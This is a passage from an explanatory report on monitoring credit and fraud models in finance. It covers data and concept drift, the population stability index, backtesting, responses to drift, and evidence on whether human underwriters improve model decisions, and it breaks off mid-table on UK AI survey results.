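The applicants may change, which researchers call data drift. For example, the lender might start advertising on a price comparison site and attract younger people with more debt. The model may have learned the right pattern overall, but it now assesses many applicants of a kind that was rare in its training data, and its errors are larger for them.

In concept drift, applicants look the same on paper but the link between inputs and outcomes changes. Applicants with two missed payments might default at a rate of 8% one year and 14% the next, after mortgage costs rise. Customers can also cause concept drift by working out which behaviour improves their scores. In *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), an interview study of Kenyan lenders, one participant said that customers could raise their credit limits by using their accounts more often. The lender added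 other inputs to prevent this.

Staff can also start using the model for something new, as when a collections team uses its estimates to decide whom to phone first. The Federal Reserve suggests analysing the new use and reviewing the existing controls before extending a model. Monitoring also has to catch new uses that nobody submitted for review. Comparing a monthly count of the model's decisions by product with the approved uses in the inventory would reveal them.

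Some apparent drift comes from a fault or quirk in the data. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a scorecard that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of high risk. A new lender enters the market and checks everyone's credit file for marketing purposes. Every applicant then has one more enquiry and looks riskier, though nobody's finances have changed. If developers retrain a model on faulty data, they build the fault into the model.

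### What staff can see before outcomes arrive

A lender that grants a loan in January 2027 learns its 12-month outcome in January 2028. If the relationship between the model's inputs and loan outcomes changed at the start of 2027, the lender would approve about 55,000 loans before it could run the first full check. Fraud teams wait 30 to 180 days for confirmed outcomes, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026). Insurers can wait years to learn how a claim turned out.

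Staff track the distribution of scores, the distribution of each input and the share of missing records, because changes in these are visible the same day. These checks can catch data drift and broken feeds. They cannot catch pure concept drift, because a fixed model gives the same estimates to the same kinds of applicants even if those applicants have become more likely to default.

Some commercial and open-source tools estimate a model's current accuracy from its own predicted probabilities. If the model gives 1,000 applicants a 6% chance of default, the tool assumes that about 60 will default and calculates accuracy on that basis. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that this works only while the model is well calibrated, and that concept drift destroys calibration. The tool then typically overestimates the model's accuracy when staff most need a warning.

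Lenders learn within weeks whether a new borrower has missed the first payment, and a rise in missed first payments is probably their best early sign of concept drift. This measure doesn't capture borrowers who pay for eight months and then lose their jobs.

### The population stability index

The standard measure of data drift in credit is the population stability index. Staff sort applicants into bands, usually by score, and calculate each band's share of applicants now and when developers built the model. For each band, they subtract the old share from the new one and multiply the result by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new share to the old. The index is the sum of these products over all bands.

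| Score band | Share at build | Share now | Difference | Logarithm of now ÷ build | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 20% | 10% | −0.10 | −0.693 | 0.069 |
| Fairly low | 30% | 25% | −0.05 | −0.182 | 0.009 |
| Fairly high | 30% | 35% | +0.05 | +0.154 | 0.008 |
| Highest risk | 20% | 30% | +0.10 | +0.405 | 0.041 |
| All | 100% | 100% | | | 0.127 |

Each product is positive because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so a rise in one band cannot cancel a fall in another. The index also does not show the direction of the change. If the shares had moved the other way, to 30%, 35%, 25% and 10%, the lender's applicants would have become safer, but the index would still be 0.127.

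By custom, an index below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and 0.25 or more a substantial one. By that standard the change in the table is small, even though the highest-risk band has grown by half. Du Pisanie and colleagues trace the thresholds to a rule of thumb by the credit scoring author Edward Lewis. In *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, Yurdakul (2018) objected that people use the thresholds without knowing how often they raise false alarms or miss real changes.

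Both rates depend on the number of applicants. If the applicant population hasn't changed and the build sample is large, the index averages roughly the number of bands minus one, divided by the number of new applicants. With ten bands and 50 applicants that is 9 ÷ 50 = 0.18, already in the "small change" range. With four bands and 8,000 applicants, about a month's worth at the hypothetical lender, it is 0.0004. The lender's 0.127 is over 300 times that, so its applicants have changed. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) finds that fixed thresholds trigger model rebuilds too often in small samples and not often enough in large ones.

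Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, measured the false alarms by drawing 30 daily batches with no drift from a public dataset on incomes and raising an alarm whenever the index passed 0.2. With 50 records a day, the alarm went off on all 30 days. With 150 records it went off on about 12 days, with 200 on an average of 1.6, and with 300 on none. Staff at a small lender that checks its index daily could therefore easily learn to ignore the alarm. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, gave a false alarm on less than one day in 30 at every batch size.

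When lenders have many customers, statistical tests can flag changes too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues compared two samples of 100,000 customers in which the share of men rose from 50% to 50.5%. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test found a significant difference, with a p-value of 0.15%, though the change was too small to justify rebuilding a model. A better approach is to multiply each band's new share by its usual default rate to estimate how many more defaults, or how many fewer approvals, to expect. Lenders should also do this for each input separately, because changes in two inputs can offset each other and leave the average estimate unchanged.

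### A backtest worked through

Backtesting means comparing a model's past predictions with what then happened. Suppose the lender takes 2,500 loans it granted a year ago, for which the model predicted an average default rate of 4%, or 100 defaults. The actual number was 125.

Chance alone would produce some variation. If each loan defaults independently of the others, the standard deviation of the number of defaults is √(2,500 × 0.04 × 0.96) = √96, or about 9.8. The 25 extra defaults are 25 ÷ 9.8 ≈ 2.6 standard deviations above the prediction. If the model were right, a result this high would occur less than 1% of the time. With only 100 loans, the same proportional excess would be 5 defaults against a predicted 4, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance.

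The conclusion is weaker than it looks because borrowers don't default independently. A recession affects them all at once. If the economy typically moves the lender's default rate by 0.8 percentage points from year to year, the standard deviation rises from 9.8 to about 22 defaults, and the excess is only 1.1 standard deviations. The lender might reasonably attribute that excess to the year's economy rather than to the model.

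The lender still has to act, because the losses are the same either way. An actual default rate of 5% is below the lender's break-even rate of 8%, but some of these borrowers had estimates of 7%. If their risk was also a quarter higher than predicted, it was 8.75%, and the lender lost money on them.

Staff should next split the result by score band. If defaults are a quarter higher than predicted in every band, the model still ranks people correctly and only its predicted probabilities need raising. If nearly all the excess comes from one band, the problem is more specific. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) proposes checks for the first case, where managers may take a stable AUC as proof that the model is safe even though the probabilities they use for decisions and pricing have shifted.

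### Evidence from live systems

The Covid pandemic was the best-known test of models already in use. In *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*, Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020) reported on an August 2020 Bank of England survey of 26 banks that held about 88% of UK bank assets. Around 35% of the banks (about nine) said the pandemic had hurt the performance of their machine learning models. Bholat and colleagues thought the likely cause was sudden changes in unemployment and mortgage payment breaks, which also forced banks to recalibrate traditional models.

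The survey is often cited, but it is weak evidence. The banks reported only whether the effect was small or large, and nobody measured how important the affected models were. In August 2020 no lender could know the 12-month outcome of a loan granted after the first lockdown, so some of the damage had yet to appear. The survey also found that 35% of banks had become more willing to take risks with machine learning because of the pandemic. The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* sensibly concluded that firms needed more continuous monitoring instead of one-off tests.

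More recent studies measure the decline, mostly in fraud detection. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tracked a fraud detector over four periods. Without updates, the detector's F1 score, which combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alerts that are correct, fell from 0.27 to 0.20. Retraining raised the score by 6% to 10% in each period but did not stop the decline. The best model for the last period scored 0.22 and was not the one trained on the most recent data. The detector was weak from the start, so a good one may not decline by the same amount.

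*Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026) reports a steeper drop for a model trained to find illicit transactions and then tested on a later period. Its average precision, which summarises the share of its alerts that are correct across all cutoffs, fell from 0.925 to 0.537. AUC fell much less, from 0.977 to 0.853. Part of the fall in average precision came from illicit transactions becoming rarer, which increases the share of false alerts for any model.

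Live fraud figures are also noisy. *SR-Fraud* (2026) uses nine weeks of data from a production payment system, in which the weekly number of frauds ranged from 38 to 235. If a model truly catches 80% of frauds, its measured catch rate in a week with 38 frauds has a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points, so a fall to 72% is weak evidence that the model has got worse. In the week with 235 frauds, the same fall would be about three standard deviations and would warrant urgent investigation.

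A model's total loss can hide harm to particular groups of customers. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) gives an example in which drift in a fraud model moved wrongly declined payments from some groups of customers to others, while the total loss hardly changed. The loss measure also gave a wrongly declined payment one-tenth the weight of a missed fraud, so missed fraud made up most of the total. A bank that monitored only total losses would not notice that one group's payments were being wrongly declined more often. Even a monitor designed to detect such shifts caught only 83% of weak drifts at its most sensitive setting.

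Evidence from models in use in a bank's compliance team is scarcer. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a model for detecting money mules, people who let criminals move money through their accounts. It ran live for one month with three full-time analysts, and over 89% of its alerts were useful, compared with 61% under the old rules. This is a good result for the analysts' workload, but a month is too short to show drift, and the share of useful alerts does not account for mules the model missed.

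### What people do when an alarm goes off

The first step is to find the cause, because the right response depends on it. An analyst at the hypothetical lender would check the data feeds, then look for changes in products, marketing and the way staff use the model. In the backtest, she might find that 20 of the 25 extra defaults came from people who applied through the price comparison site.

While she investigates, the lender can apply a post-model adjustment. Multiplying every estimate by 1.25 (125 ÷ 100) would correct the average, and the lender would then decline anyone whose original estimate was above 6.4%. That would also turn away good applicants from other channels, so adjusting only the estimates for the comparison site's applicants would be fairer and probably more profitable. The PRA expects firms to show results with and without the adjustment, and to write down in advance when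 they will reduce or remove it.

The lender can also restrict use, for example by sending all applicants from the comparison site to underwriters or capping their loans at a small amount. This limits losses without relying on an estimate of the right multiplier, but it takes staff time.

When the patterns a model learned change, engineers usually retrain it, but in lending it is often too early to do so. The model can learn the new pattern only from loans granted after the change whose outcomes are known. If the change happened three months ago, nearly all the usable data come from before it, and the retrained model would repeat the old mistake. In fraud detection, outcomes are known soon enough for retraining to work.

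Going back to an older model makes sense when a new version is at fault. It makes less sense when the world has changed, since the older model reflects current conditions even less. To switch back quickly, firms have to keep the old version and its data feeds running. In slides for its *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), held with 21 firms that October, the PRA suggested that firms approve fallback models in advance, because a machine learning model could deteriorate too abruptly for staff to repair it in time. Stopping the model altogether is the last resort, and the PRA also suggested kill switches for extreme cases.

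In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) tested whether a mix of responses works better than simply retraining. Their system retrained only when it had detected drift, had enough recent outcomes and had measured worse performance. Otherwise it alerted a person. Each retrained model first went through a limited trial on live cases, and if it failed, the system restored the old one.

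They compared this with six simpler policies on 13 data streams, eight real and five with artificial drift added. No policy was best everywhere. When retraining was cheap, frequent retraining did best, and the trial stage did more harm than good on 11 of the 13 streams. When retraining was more expensive, the mixed approach beat retraining at every alarm, retraining on a schedule and doing nothing, but only on four streams and only within a limited range of costs. Before any real drift had begun, it also retrained only an eighth to a third as often as the policy that retrained at every alarm. On the stream with deliberately corrupted data, the system restored old models as intended but still did worse than policies that just retrained.

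Retraining a bank's credit model is expensive because validators have to check the result, so the cases with higher retraining costs are the relevant ones. The experiment left out both that checking and the customer's interest in not being wrongly refused. It weakly supports caution about automatic retraining in lending.

Firms should set the triggers for these responses in advance, because a model owner who sees a 6% fall in performance and only then has to judge whether it matters will usually decide that it doesn't. *ChequeMark* (2026), which describes a model for cheque fraud, proposes two triggers: a fall of more than 5% in the model's 30-day average precision, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test with a p-value below 0.01 on an important input. Either would prompt staff to consider retraining, which managers would have to approve. The performance trigger is good, but the input trigger would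 go off constantly at a bank with 100,000 deposits a month, for the reason du Pisanie and colleagues showed. The developers had not yet deployed any of this.

### Models that update themselves

When a model refits itself every month, comparing its expected default rate with that of the last validated version catches some slow changes but not all. An update might newly approve 500 applicants and newly decline 500 others with the same average risk. The expected default rate would not change, but 1,000 people would get a different decision.

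A lender can detect changes that build up over successive updates by running every version of the model on the same file of, say, 10,000 past applications. If each monthly update changes 50 decisions, or 0.5%, up to 600 could differ from the validated version's after a year. At that rate, the decisions on up to 6,000 of the lender's 100,000 annual applications could differ. The lender might run quick automatic tests at every update and require a fresh validation once 2% of decisions differ from the approved version's. That threshold is a judgement that should depend on how much the lender would lose if those decisions were wrong, and someone other than the developers should set it.

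The PRA found that firms generally varied the frequency of monitoring by a model's importance but set no numerical limits in their policies. It warned that checks every six months may be too infrequent for models that recalibrate themselves. Under its principles, when a model changes, firms should also compare its output before and after the change with actual outcomes, which takes a year for a 12-month loan.

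That delay is a good reason to doubt whether a credit model should update itself at all. If the newest usable loans are already a year old, refitting every month adds little new information and makes more work for validators. Very short loans are different because their outcomes are known sooner. In the Kenyan interviews, one large bank updated its behavioural models every month. Another lender, some of whose loans lasted only seven days, updated less often and preferred to rely on its understanding of borrowers' psychology, although it could have checked that understanding against outcomes sooner than the bank could.

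### Analysts' decisions as training data

In fraud and money laundering detection, much of what a model learns comes from the people who review its alerts. An analyst marks a flagged payment as fraudulent or legitimate, and developers add the label to the next round of training data.

Feeding analysts' labels back into a model helps when the labels are right. *Enhancing Financial Fraud Detection with Human-in-the-Loop Feedback and Feedback Propagation* (2024) tested several algorithms with and without analysts' labels. On one financial fraud dataset, the labels raised AUC by 7.2% on average. Spreading each label to related transactions added another 2.2%, though it also spreads any mistakes in the labels. Even a small number of labels helped the models keep up with new kinds of fraud.

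Suppose a new scam produces 200 alerts, and analysts who haven't seen it before close 120 of them as legitimate. The developers retrain the model on these labels, and it learns that payments of this kind are fraudulent 40% of the time, when the true figure is 100%. If the bank sends analysts only payments with an estimated risk above 50%, they stop seeing the scam and can't correct the error. The share of alerts that turn out to be useful may even improve. In card fraud, victims usually complain and the bank can correct its records, but nobody complains to the bank about successful money laundering.

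Even if analysts never make a mistake, a model may not learn the true pattern of fraud, because they check only the cases it selects. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, studied insurers that always investigate the claims with the highest estimated chance of fraud. Their simulations suggest that these insurers may never learn the true pattern, however many claims they investigate. When the insurer instead picked claims at random, with each claim's chance of being picked proportional to its estimated chance of fraud, its model did learn the pattern.

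Suppose an insurer receives equal numbers of windscreen and theft claims and can investigate 300. It believes that 10% of theft claims and 1% of windscreen claims are fraudulent, but the true rate for windscreens is 8%. If it investigates only the claims it thinks most likely to be fraudulent, it checks 300 theft claims and never learns that its 1% estimate is wrong. With the random method, it investigates about 27 windscreen claims among the 300 and finds around two frauds, where it expected 0.3. A few rounds would correct the estimate. If the 1% estimate had been right, the insurer would have missed two or three theft frauds by investigating those 27 windscreen claims instead, which is a small loss.

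The simulations assume that an investigation always reveals the truth and that the model has the right general form, but either assumption may fail in practice. To reduce errors from investigations, a bank can have a second analyst review a sample of closed alerts without seeing the first analyst's decision. It can also record whether each label came from a customer's confirmation or only from an analyst's opinion, so that developers can weight the two kinds of label differently.

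## Do human reviewers improve a model's decisions?

Underwriters at the hypothetical lender read the 10,000 applications a year that the model refers to them, and can overrule any of its recommendations. Suppose 1,000 of those recommendations are wrong. If the underwriters reverse 2,000 recommendations but cannot tell which are wrong, they will on average correct 200 mistakes and make 1,800 new ones, leaving 2,600 wrong decisions. If they accept every recommendation, the 1,000 mistakes remain. Besides automation bias, researchers describe the opposite fault, algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a machine's advice too readily. A reviewer can have both faults, accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice.

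### An experiment with bankers and recruiters

In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested 1,411 banking and personnel professionals in Italy and Germany. They first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. For the lending task, each applicant received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and chose how much to repay. The average repayment was 108 points. For the hiring task, applicants added up as many sets of numbers as they could in five minutes.

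The researchers then trained two AI systems for each task to predict which applicants would do best. The "generic" system used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. The "fair" system left out gender and nationality. Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times and was paid according to how well one of the applicants they chose had done. Of the 1,411 professionals, 460 chose without AI, 474 saw the fair system's recommendations and 477 saw the generic system's. The researchers told the generic group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

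The bankers with AI did no better than those without it, who did about as well as if they had picked at random.

| Average repayment on a 100-point loan | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants the bankers chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Applicants the AI recommended | n/a | 114.9 | 119.8 |

Even when the AI strongly preferred one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the fair system no more often than the generic one.

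The recommendations still affected who got chosen. Without AI, the professionals as a group favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair system and reversed with the generic system, which favoured men and Germans. Italian applicants were also disadvantaged under the generic system. The fair system did not remove the German professionals' bias against Italians. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, describes the behaviour as algorithm aversion. That seems right for accuracy, but the professionals still followed the advice enough to pick up its bias.

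How much people later said they had relied on the AI did not predict how often they had followed it. So a bank will learn little by asking its underwriters whether they think independently.

The professionals saw only the six facts about each applicant that the generic system also used, so they had no information about the applicants that the AI lacked. The repayments probably reflected generosity more than ability to pay. The AI's lead may also be exaggerated, because the researchers did not check it on a separate set of applicants. The experiment is good evidence that people add little by reconsidering data a model has already used, but weaker evidence about underwriters who can gather more information, for example by phoning an applicant's employer.

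### Explanations, warnings and prompts

All the professionals who had AI advice also saw a grade for each characteristic, so the experiment cannot show whether explanations helped. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) cites a series of other studies in which people often accepted wrong recommendations, and accepted more of them when the model gave an explanation, whether or not the explanation was correct. A list of plausible reasons can make an estimate more convincing to an underwriter without showing whether it is right.

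Another approach is to tell reviewers when the model is unsure. Sargeant and colleagues compare withholding an uncertain prediction, so that the reviewer decides alone, with showing it alongside a warning. They prefer the warning on legal grounds. Models tend to be less certain about groups with thin credit records, so withholding predictions would leave those groups more often with slower, less consistent human decisions, which could be unlawful discrimination in the UK. Sargeant and colleagues leave open whether warnings improve decisions.

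A lender that warns reviewers about uncertain estimates should flag the ones close to its cutoff. Sargeant and colleagues instead measure uncertainty by entropy, which runs from 0, when the model is sure, to 1, when it gives both outcomes a 50% chance. The hypothetical lender would easily refuse someone with a 50% chance of default. Its difficult decisions are about applicants near the break-even rate of 8%, where entropy is only 0.4, so an entropy warning would flag the wrong files. Warnings also do little if staff can click past them, as a Citigroup trader did in 2022.

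*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges who use risk-scoring algorithms, describes a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. It also reports that judges often override algorithms in practice. These findings suggest that people frequently ignore advice, while the studies Sargeant and colleagues cite suggest that people accept too much of it. Both can be true, since people seem to be poor at telling which advice to take.

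Automation bias is also hard to prove in a particular case. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a court would need to know what an unbiased reviewer would have decided, and that people may disagree about which decision is fair. It concludes that expert testimony is the only workable proof for now. Proof is slightly easier in lending, because a repaid loan shows that approving it was financially sound, though not that the lender treated the other applicants fairly.

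Prompting reviewers to be sceptical may help. In *The Power of Disagreement*, a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when prompted to evaluate AI recommendations critically rather than accept them automatically. According to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), disagreeing with the AI sometimes led to better results for both lenders and borrowers. Such prompts are more likely to help officers who accept nearly every recommendation, so these results are consistent with the European experiment, where the bankers already disagreed a great deal.

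### Experiments inside working lenders

Three experiments studied real credit decisions. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) gave some lenders a tool to adjust a machine's recommendations. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) compared human underwriters with full automation. In *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, Paravisini and Schoar (2015) gave credit scores to loan committees that had previously worked without them.

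| Study | Setting | What chance decided | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues | Firms that supply goods on credit | Which suppliers got the tool | 428 suppliers with almost 500,000 customers |
| Jansen and colleagues | One of the ten largest US car lenders | Whether a machine or a person handled an application | About 2 million applications, 140,000 loans |
| Paravisini and Schoar | Colombian bank lending to small businesses | Whether, and when, the committee saw a score | Eight branches over four months |

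The suppliers in Costello and colleagues' experiment used a service called Credit2B, whose neural network predicted which customers would pay late and recommended a credit limit for each. From the end of November 2018, about half the suppliers could move a slider to raise or lower that limit, and were told to use their expertise and private information. Suppliers already had some freedom to depart from the recommendation, within their employers' controls, so the experiment compares more discretion with less.

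Suppliers with the slider moved further from the recommendations. They did not lend more in total but shifted credit between customers, and their late payments fell by 13% more than the other suppliers' did. The gain came only from private firms with no social media accounts, about which the model had little information. For listed companies, and for private firms with social media accounts, the model's limits worked just as well.

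Late payments got worse among customers that several suppliers were competing for. But sales orders rose 68% more at suppliers with the slider, so some of them may have knowingly accepted slower payment to win business. A model trained only to predict late payment cannot make that trade-off. Still, 68% is a surprisingly large effect for a slider, so it deserves some caution.

The follow-up lasted two months, which is too short to show many real defaults. The researchers did not preregister their analysis, and they inferred use of the slider from the amounts lent because the system did not save the adjustments. Costello also sat on the service's advisory board.

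Jansen and colleagues studied a car lender that began sending half of its applications to an automated system in 2013. The system's loans made a profit of about 29%, compared with 26.4% for the underwriters' loans. The system's default rate was 1.6 percentage points (6.8%) lower, which implies that nearly a quarter of the underwriters' loans defaulted. The system's interest rates were also 0.44 percentage points higher on average.

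The gap was largest for loans just below one of the lender's limits. Any loan above 125% of the car's value needed an exception and a higher rate. Underwriters were competing with other lenders for loans from car dealers, and favoured risky borrowers just below the limit, whom they could offer a low rate. After three years, the machine's loans in this group had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters'. The published version of *Rise of the Machines* adds that underwriters performed similarly to the machine on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on complex ones.

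This is the largest of the three experiments. It shows that a lender can gain by replacing underwriters, but nobody in it reviewed the machine's decisions, so it does not show what underwriters would add by checking them. Only about 7% of applications became loans, and the borrowers who accepted the machine's higher rates may have differed from those who accepted the underwriters' offers. The results also come from one lender with high default rates, so they may not apply to a bank with safer customers.

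Paravisini and Schoar worked with BancaMia, whose loan officers visit small businesses and collect the figures themselves, for instance by counting the tables a restaurant serves at lunch to estimate its sales. A committee then decides on each loan. When it cannot decide, it refers the application to a regional manager or sends the officer back for more information, and both are expensive. Committees failed to decide in 11% of cases without credit scores, and this fell by 4.6 percentage points when they had them.

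Committees in one group had to make a provisional decision before seeing the score, knowing that they would see it immediately afterwards. Three-quarters of the improvement in this group came before anyone saw the score, and committees almost never changed their decisions after seeing it. The score contained no new information, since the bank's model calculated it from the officer's own file. Paravisini and Schoar conclude that the score worked mainly by making people use the information they already had.

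Within the experiment, loans approved with and without scores had similar default rates. Paravisini and Schoar found lower defaults and higher profits at the eight participating branches than at similar branches elsewhere, but the eight were not chosen at random. The committees also turned down only 0.3% of the applications they decided without scores, so the study provides little evidence on whether reviewers catch bad loans.

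### Reviewers who know something the model doesn't

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examines which overrides work, using records from a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. The lender had used AI alone since 2021, but from mid-2023 it let loan officers make the decision after seeing the AI's recommendation. The officers added more profit when they used more soft information, meaning facts that are hard to put into a database, such as a borrower's explanation of a lawsuit. They added less when their own interests conflicted with the company's. Because this was not an experiment, the extra profit may partly come from other skills of the officers who collect more soft information.

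*Man and machine* reports a similar result in a study of 62 judges, some of whom outperformed the algorithm. The researchers gathered details from case reports that might explain why, such as homelessness, aggravating circumstances and a pretrial officer's recommendation. Adding these details made the better judges' decisions easier to predict and the worse judges' decisions harder to predict. This suggests that the better judges used the extra information consistently, though the sample is small.

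### An override analysis at the lender

Suppose the lender's underwriters approve 600 referred applicants whom the model would have declined. The model predicted that 14% of them, or 84, would default, but a year later only 60 have, which is 10%. If the model's estimates were right for these people and the loans were independent, the standard deviation would be about 8.5 defaults, so 60 is 2.8 standard deviations below the prediction. Luck alone is unlikely to explain the difference, and the underwriters seem to have had relevant information that the model's estimates didn't reflect.

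The loans still lost money. Each default cancels the profit on 11.5 repaid loans, so the 60 defaults cancelled the profit on 690, but only 540 borrowers repaid. The net loss equals the profit on 150 repaid loans. The underwriters were right that these applicants were safer than the model predicted, but their 10% default rate was still above the break-even rate of 8%. One good or bad year could also mislead the lender, because with 600 loans the true default rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7.6% to 12.4%.

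The lender can learn more if it groups the overrides by the reason the underwriter recorded. The last column counts the gain or loss in repaid loans' profit.

| Recorded reason | Loans | Defaults | Default rate | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A document the underwriter checked, such as a new job contract | 200 | 12 | 6% | +50 |
| A general good impression | 400 | 48 | 12% | −200 |
| All | 600 | 60 | 10% | −150 |

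On these figures, the lender should keep allowing the first kind of override and restrict the second, after confirming the pattern on the next year's loans. It could also add job contracts to the model's inputs.

Another possible explanation for the 10% is that the model is too harsh on all referred applicants. In that case, any 600 of them would have done equally well, and the underwriters had no special knowledge. The lender can't tell from its existing data, because applicants whom both the model and the underwriters declined never got loans. To find out, it could approve 400 of them at random, as Monedo did. If 14% defaulted, the lender would lose as much as it earns on 300 repaid loans, twice what it lost on the overrides. This would be expensive to repeat every year but may be worth doing once.

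The missing outcomes matter even more for overrides in the other direction. Suppose the underwriters also declined 900 referred applicants whom the model would have approved, with an average estimated risk of 6%. If the model was right, the lender gave up the profit on 225 repaid loans. If the underwriters had correctly spotted higher risk and 12% would have defaulted, they saved the lender an amount equal to the profit on 450 repaid loans. With the known loss of 150 included, the underwriters' overrides as a whole either cost the lender the profit on 375 loans or earned it the profit on 300, and its records are consistent with both results.

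Costello and colleagues make the same point about research on lending, which has mostly studied how lenders avoid bad borrowers because data rarely include the good borrowers they reject. An override report that covers only approved loans has the same gap. It will make a cautious underwriter look excellent because it omits the loans she refused, where she makes nearly all her mistakes.

### Ben Green's objection

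Ben Green (2021) argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments and found two flaws. People are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and the policies legitimise faulty algorithms because an agency can adopt one on the assumption that a person will catch its mistakes. This creates a false sense of security, and when something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame the person who was supposed to be checking.

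Green proposes oversight by institutions instead. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review these justifications, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

Green's argument applies to the lender's option of sending 3,000 applicants a year with short credit histories to underwriters. Nobody had checked whether underwriters judge these applicants better than the model does. By Green's standard, the lender should first test underwriters on several hundred old files from this group, with the outcomes hidden.

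Some evidence indicates that people do better than Green suggests. In Costello and colleagues' study, suppliers improved on a good model, and the Chinese loan officers added profit when they had soft information. However, these studies measured the lender's results and did not test whether reviewers would notice a seriously faulty or discriminatory model. The European experiment comes closer to testing that, and its results support Green's view.

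A second reply is that better design could fix the problem. Lu's experiment suggests that warnings and prompts might make reviewers more careful. This finding is promising but early, and it doesn't conflict with Green's proposal, since a firm would still need evidence that its own design works.

The argument is also weaker in finance than in government, because financial firms already have much of the institutional oversight Green wants. Validators test models before use, and supervisors can ask for the evidence. The public doesn't vote on a bank's credit model, but supervisors partly fill that role. The main change needed is for validators to test the reviewers as well as the model.

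Finally, human review can be worthwhile even if it doesn't improve accuracy or lower the lender's average default rate, provided that the reviewer listens and can change the result. An applicant may want to explain, for example, that a missed payment was the bank's own error. EU law already gives people a right to human review of some automated decisions.

### What reviewers need

Review is most likely to help when the reviewer has information the model lacks. The European bankers had no such information and did not improve the model's decisions, while the suppliers did best with customers on whom the model had little data. This advantage can shrink as models take in more data, so the lender should periodically check what information its underwriters still have that the model lacks.

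The timing of the model's estimate may also matter. The Colombian committees worked harder when they had to decide before the score appeared. The lender could ask underwriters to record a provisional decision before they see the model's estimate. This would protect their judgement from the model's influence and leave a record of how often the estimate changed their minds. However, the committees almost never changed their decisions after seeing the score, so showing the estimate afterwards may have little effect.

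Reviewers also need time. Green told the Financial Times that the people who check Google's decisions to ban Gmail accounts work to "a tight schedule" with many cases (Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025)). At half an hour per file, the lender's 10,000 referrals take 5,000 hours, the work of about three full-time underwriters. If referrals rise to 20,000 and the lender hires nobody, each file gets 15 minutes, and the underwriters will probably first cut the phone calls that produce new information.

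Useful feedback is hard to provide. The professionals in the European experiment asked for feedback, and the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. But if three underwriters share the 600 override approvals equally, each has 200. At a 10% default rate, an underwriter sees 20 defaults, compared with 16 at break-even, and chance alone moves that number by about four, so after a year she still can't tell whether her judgement makes money.

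A lender can give underwriters quicker feedback by including past applications with known outcomes in their training and showing them the results the same day. In some of these files, it can replace the model's estimate with a wrong one to test for automation bias without risking any money. An underwriter who accepts most of the wrong estimates has this bias.

An underwriter also needs the authority to act on what she finds. If her manager treats every override as a mistake, or requires a senior signature for each one, she will soon stop overriding the model. Unlimited authority also causes problems, as the 400 loans approved on a general impression show. A sensible compromise is to let her override the model if she records a specific reason, and to have a colleague check a sample of her overrides.

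The way underwriters are paid can undo all of this. Underwriters who earn more for winning business will tend to approve risky loans just inside the rules, as those at the car lender did. If they lose pay for each default, they will decline doubtful applicants, because nobody can count how many of those applicants would have repaid. BancaMia balanced these incentives by basing bonuses on the number and size of loans as well as on repayment. The hypothetical lender could similarly base bonuses on profit over the life of each loan and have a second underwriter review a sample of refusals.

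## What surveys and supervisory reviews find inside firms

The evidence on human reviewers comes from a few experiments and a few firms, so it cannot show how common good oversight is. To find out, regulators ask firms to describe their controls and sometimes examine those controls directly.

In the UK, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, survey firms about AI roughly every two years. They published the fourth survey on 26 October 2026. It had 196 respondents, but only 105 completed the full questionnaire, and most of the detailed results describe those 105, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Of the 105, 84 (80%) had deployed AI agents, which are AI systems that choose and carry out steps towards a goal using other software. The share among all 196 could be anywhere from 43%, if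 none of the other 91 used agents, to 89%, if all of them did.

The survey was voluntary, as the law firm Burges Salmon noted in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026). The results therefore describe only the firms that took part, and a firm with embarrassing answers could decline to reply.

### Why the 2024 and 2026 surveys don't match

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
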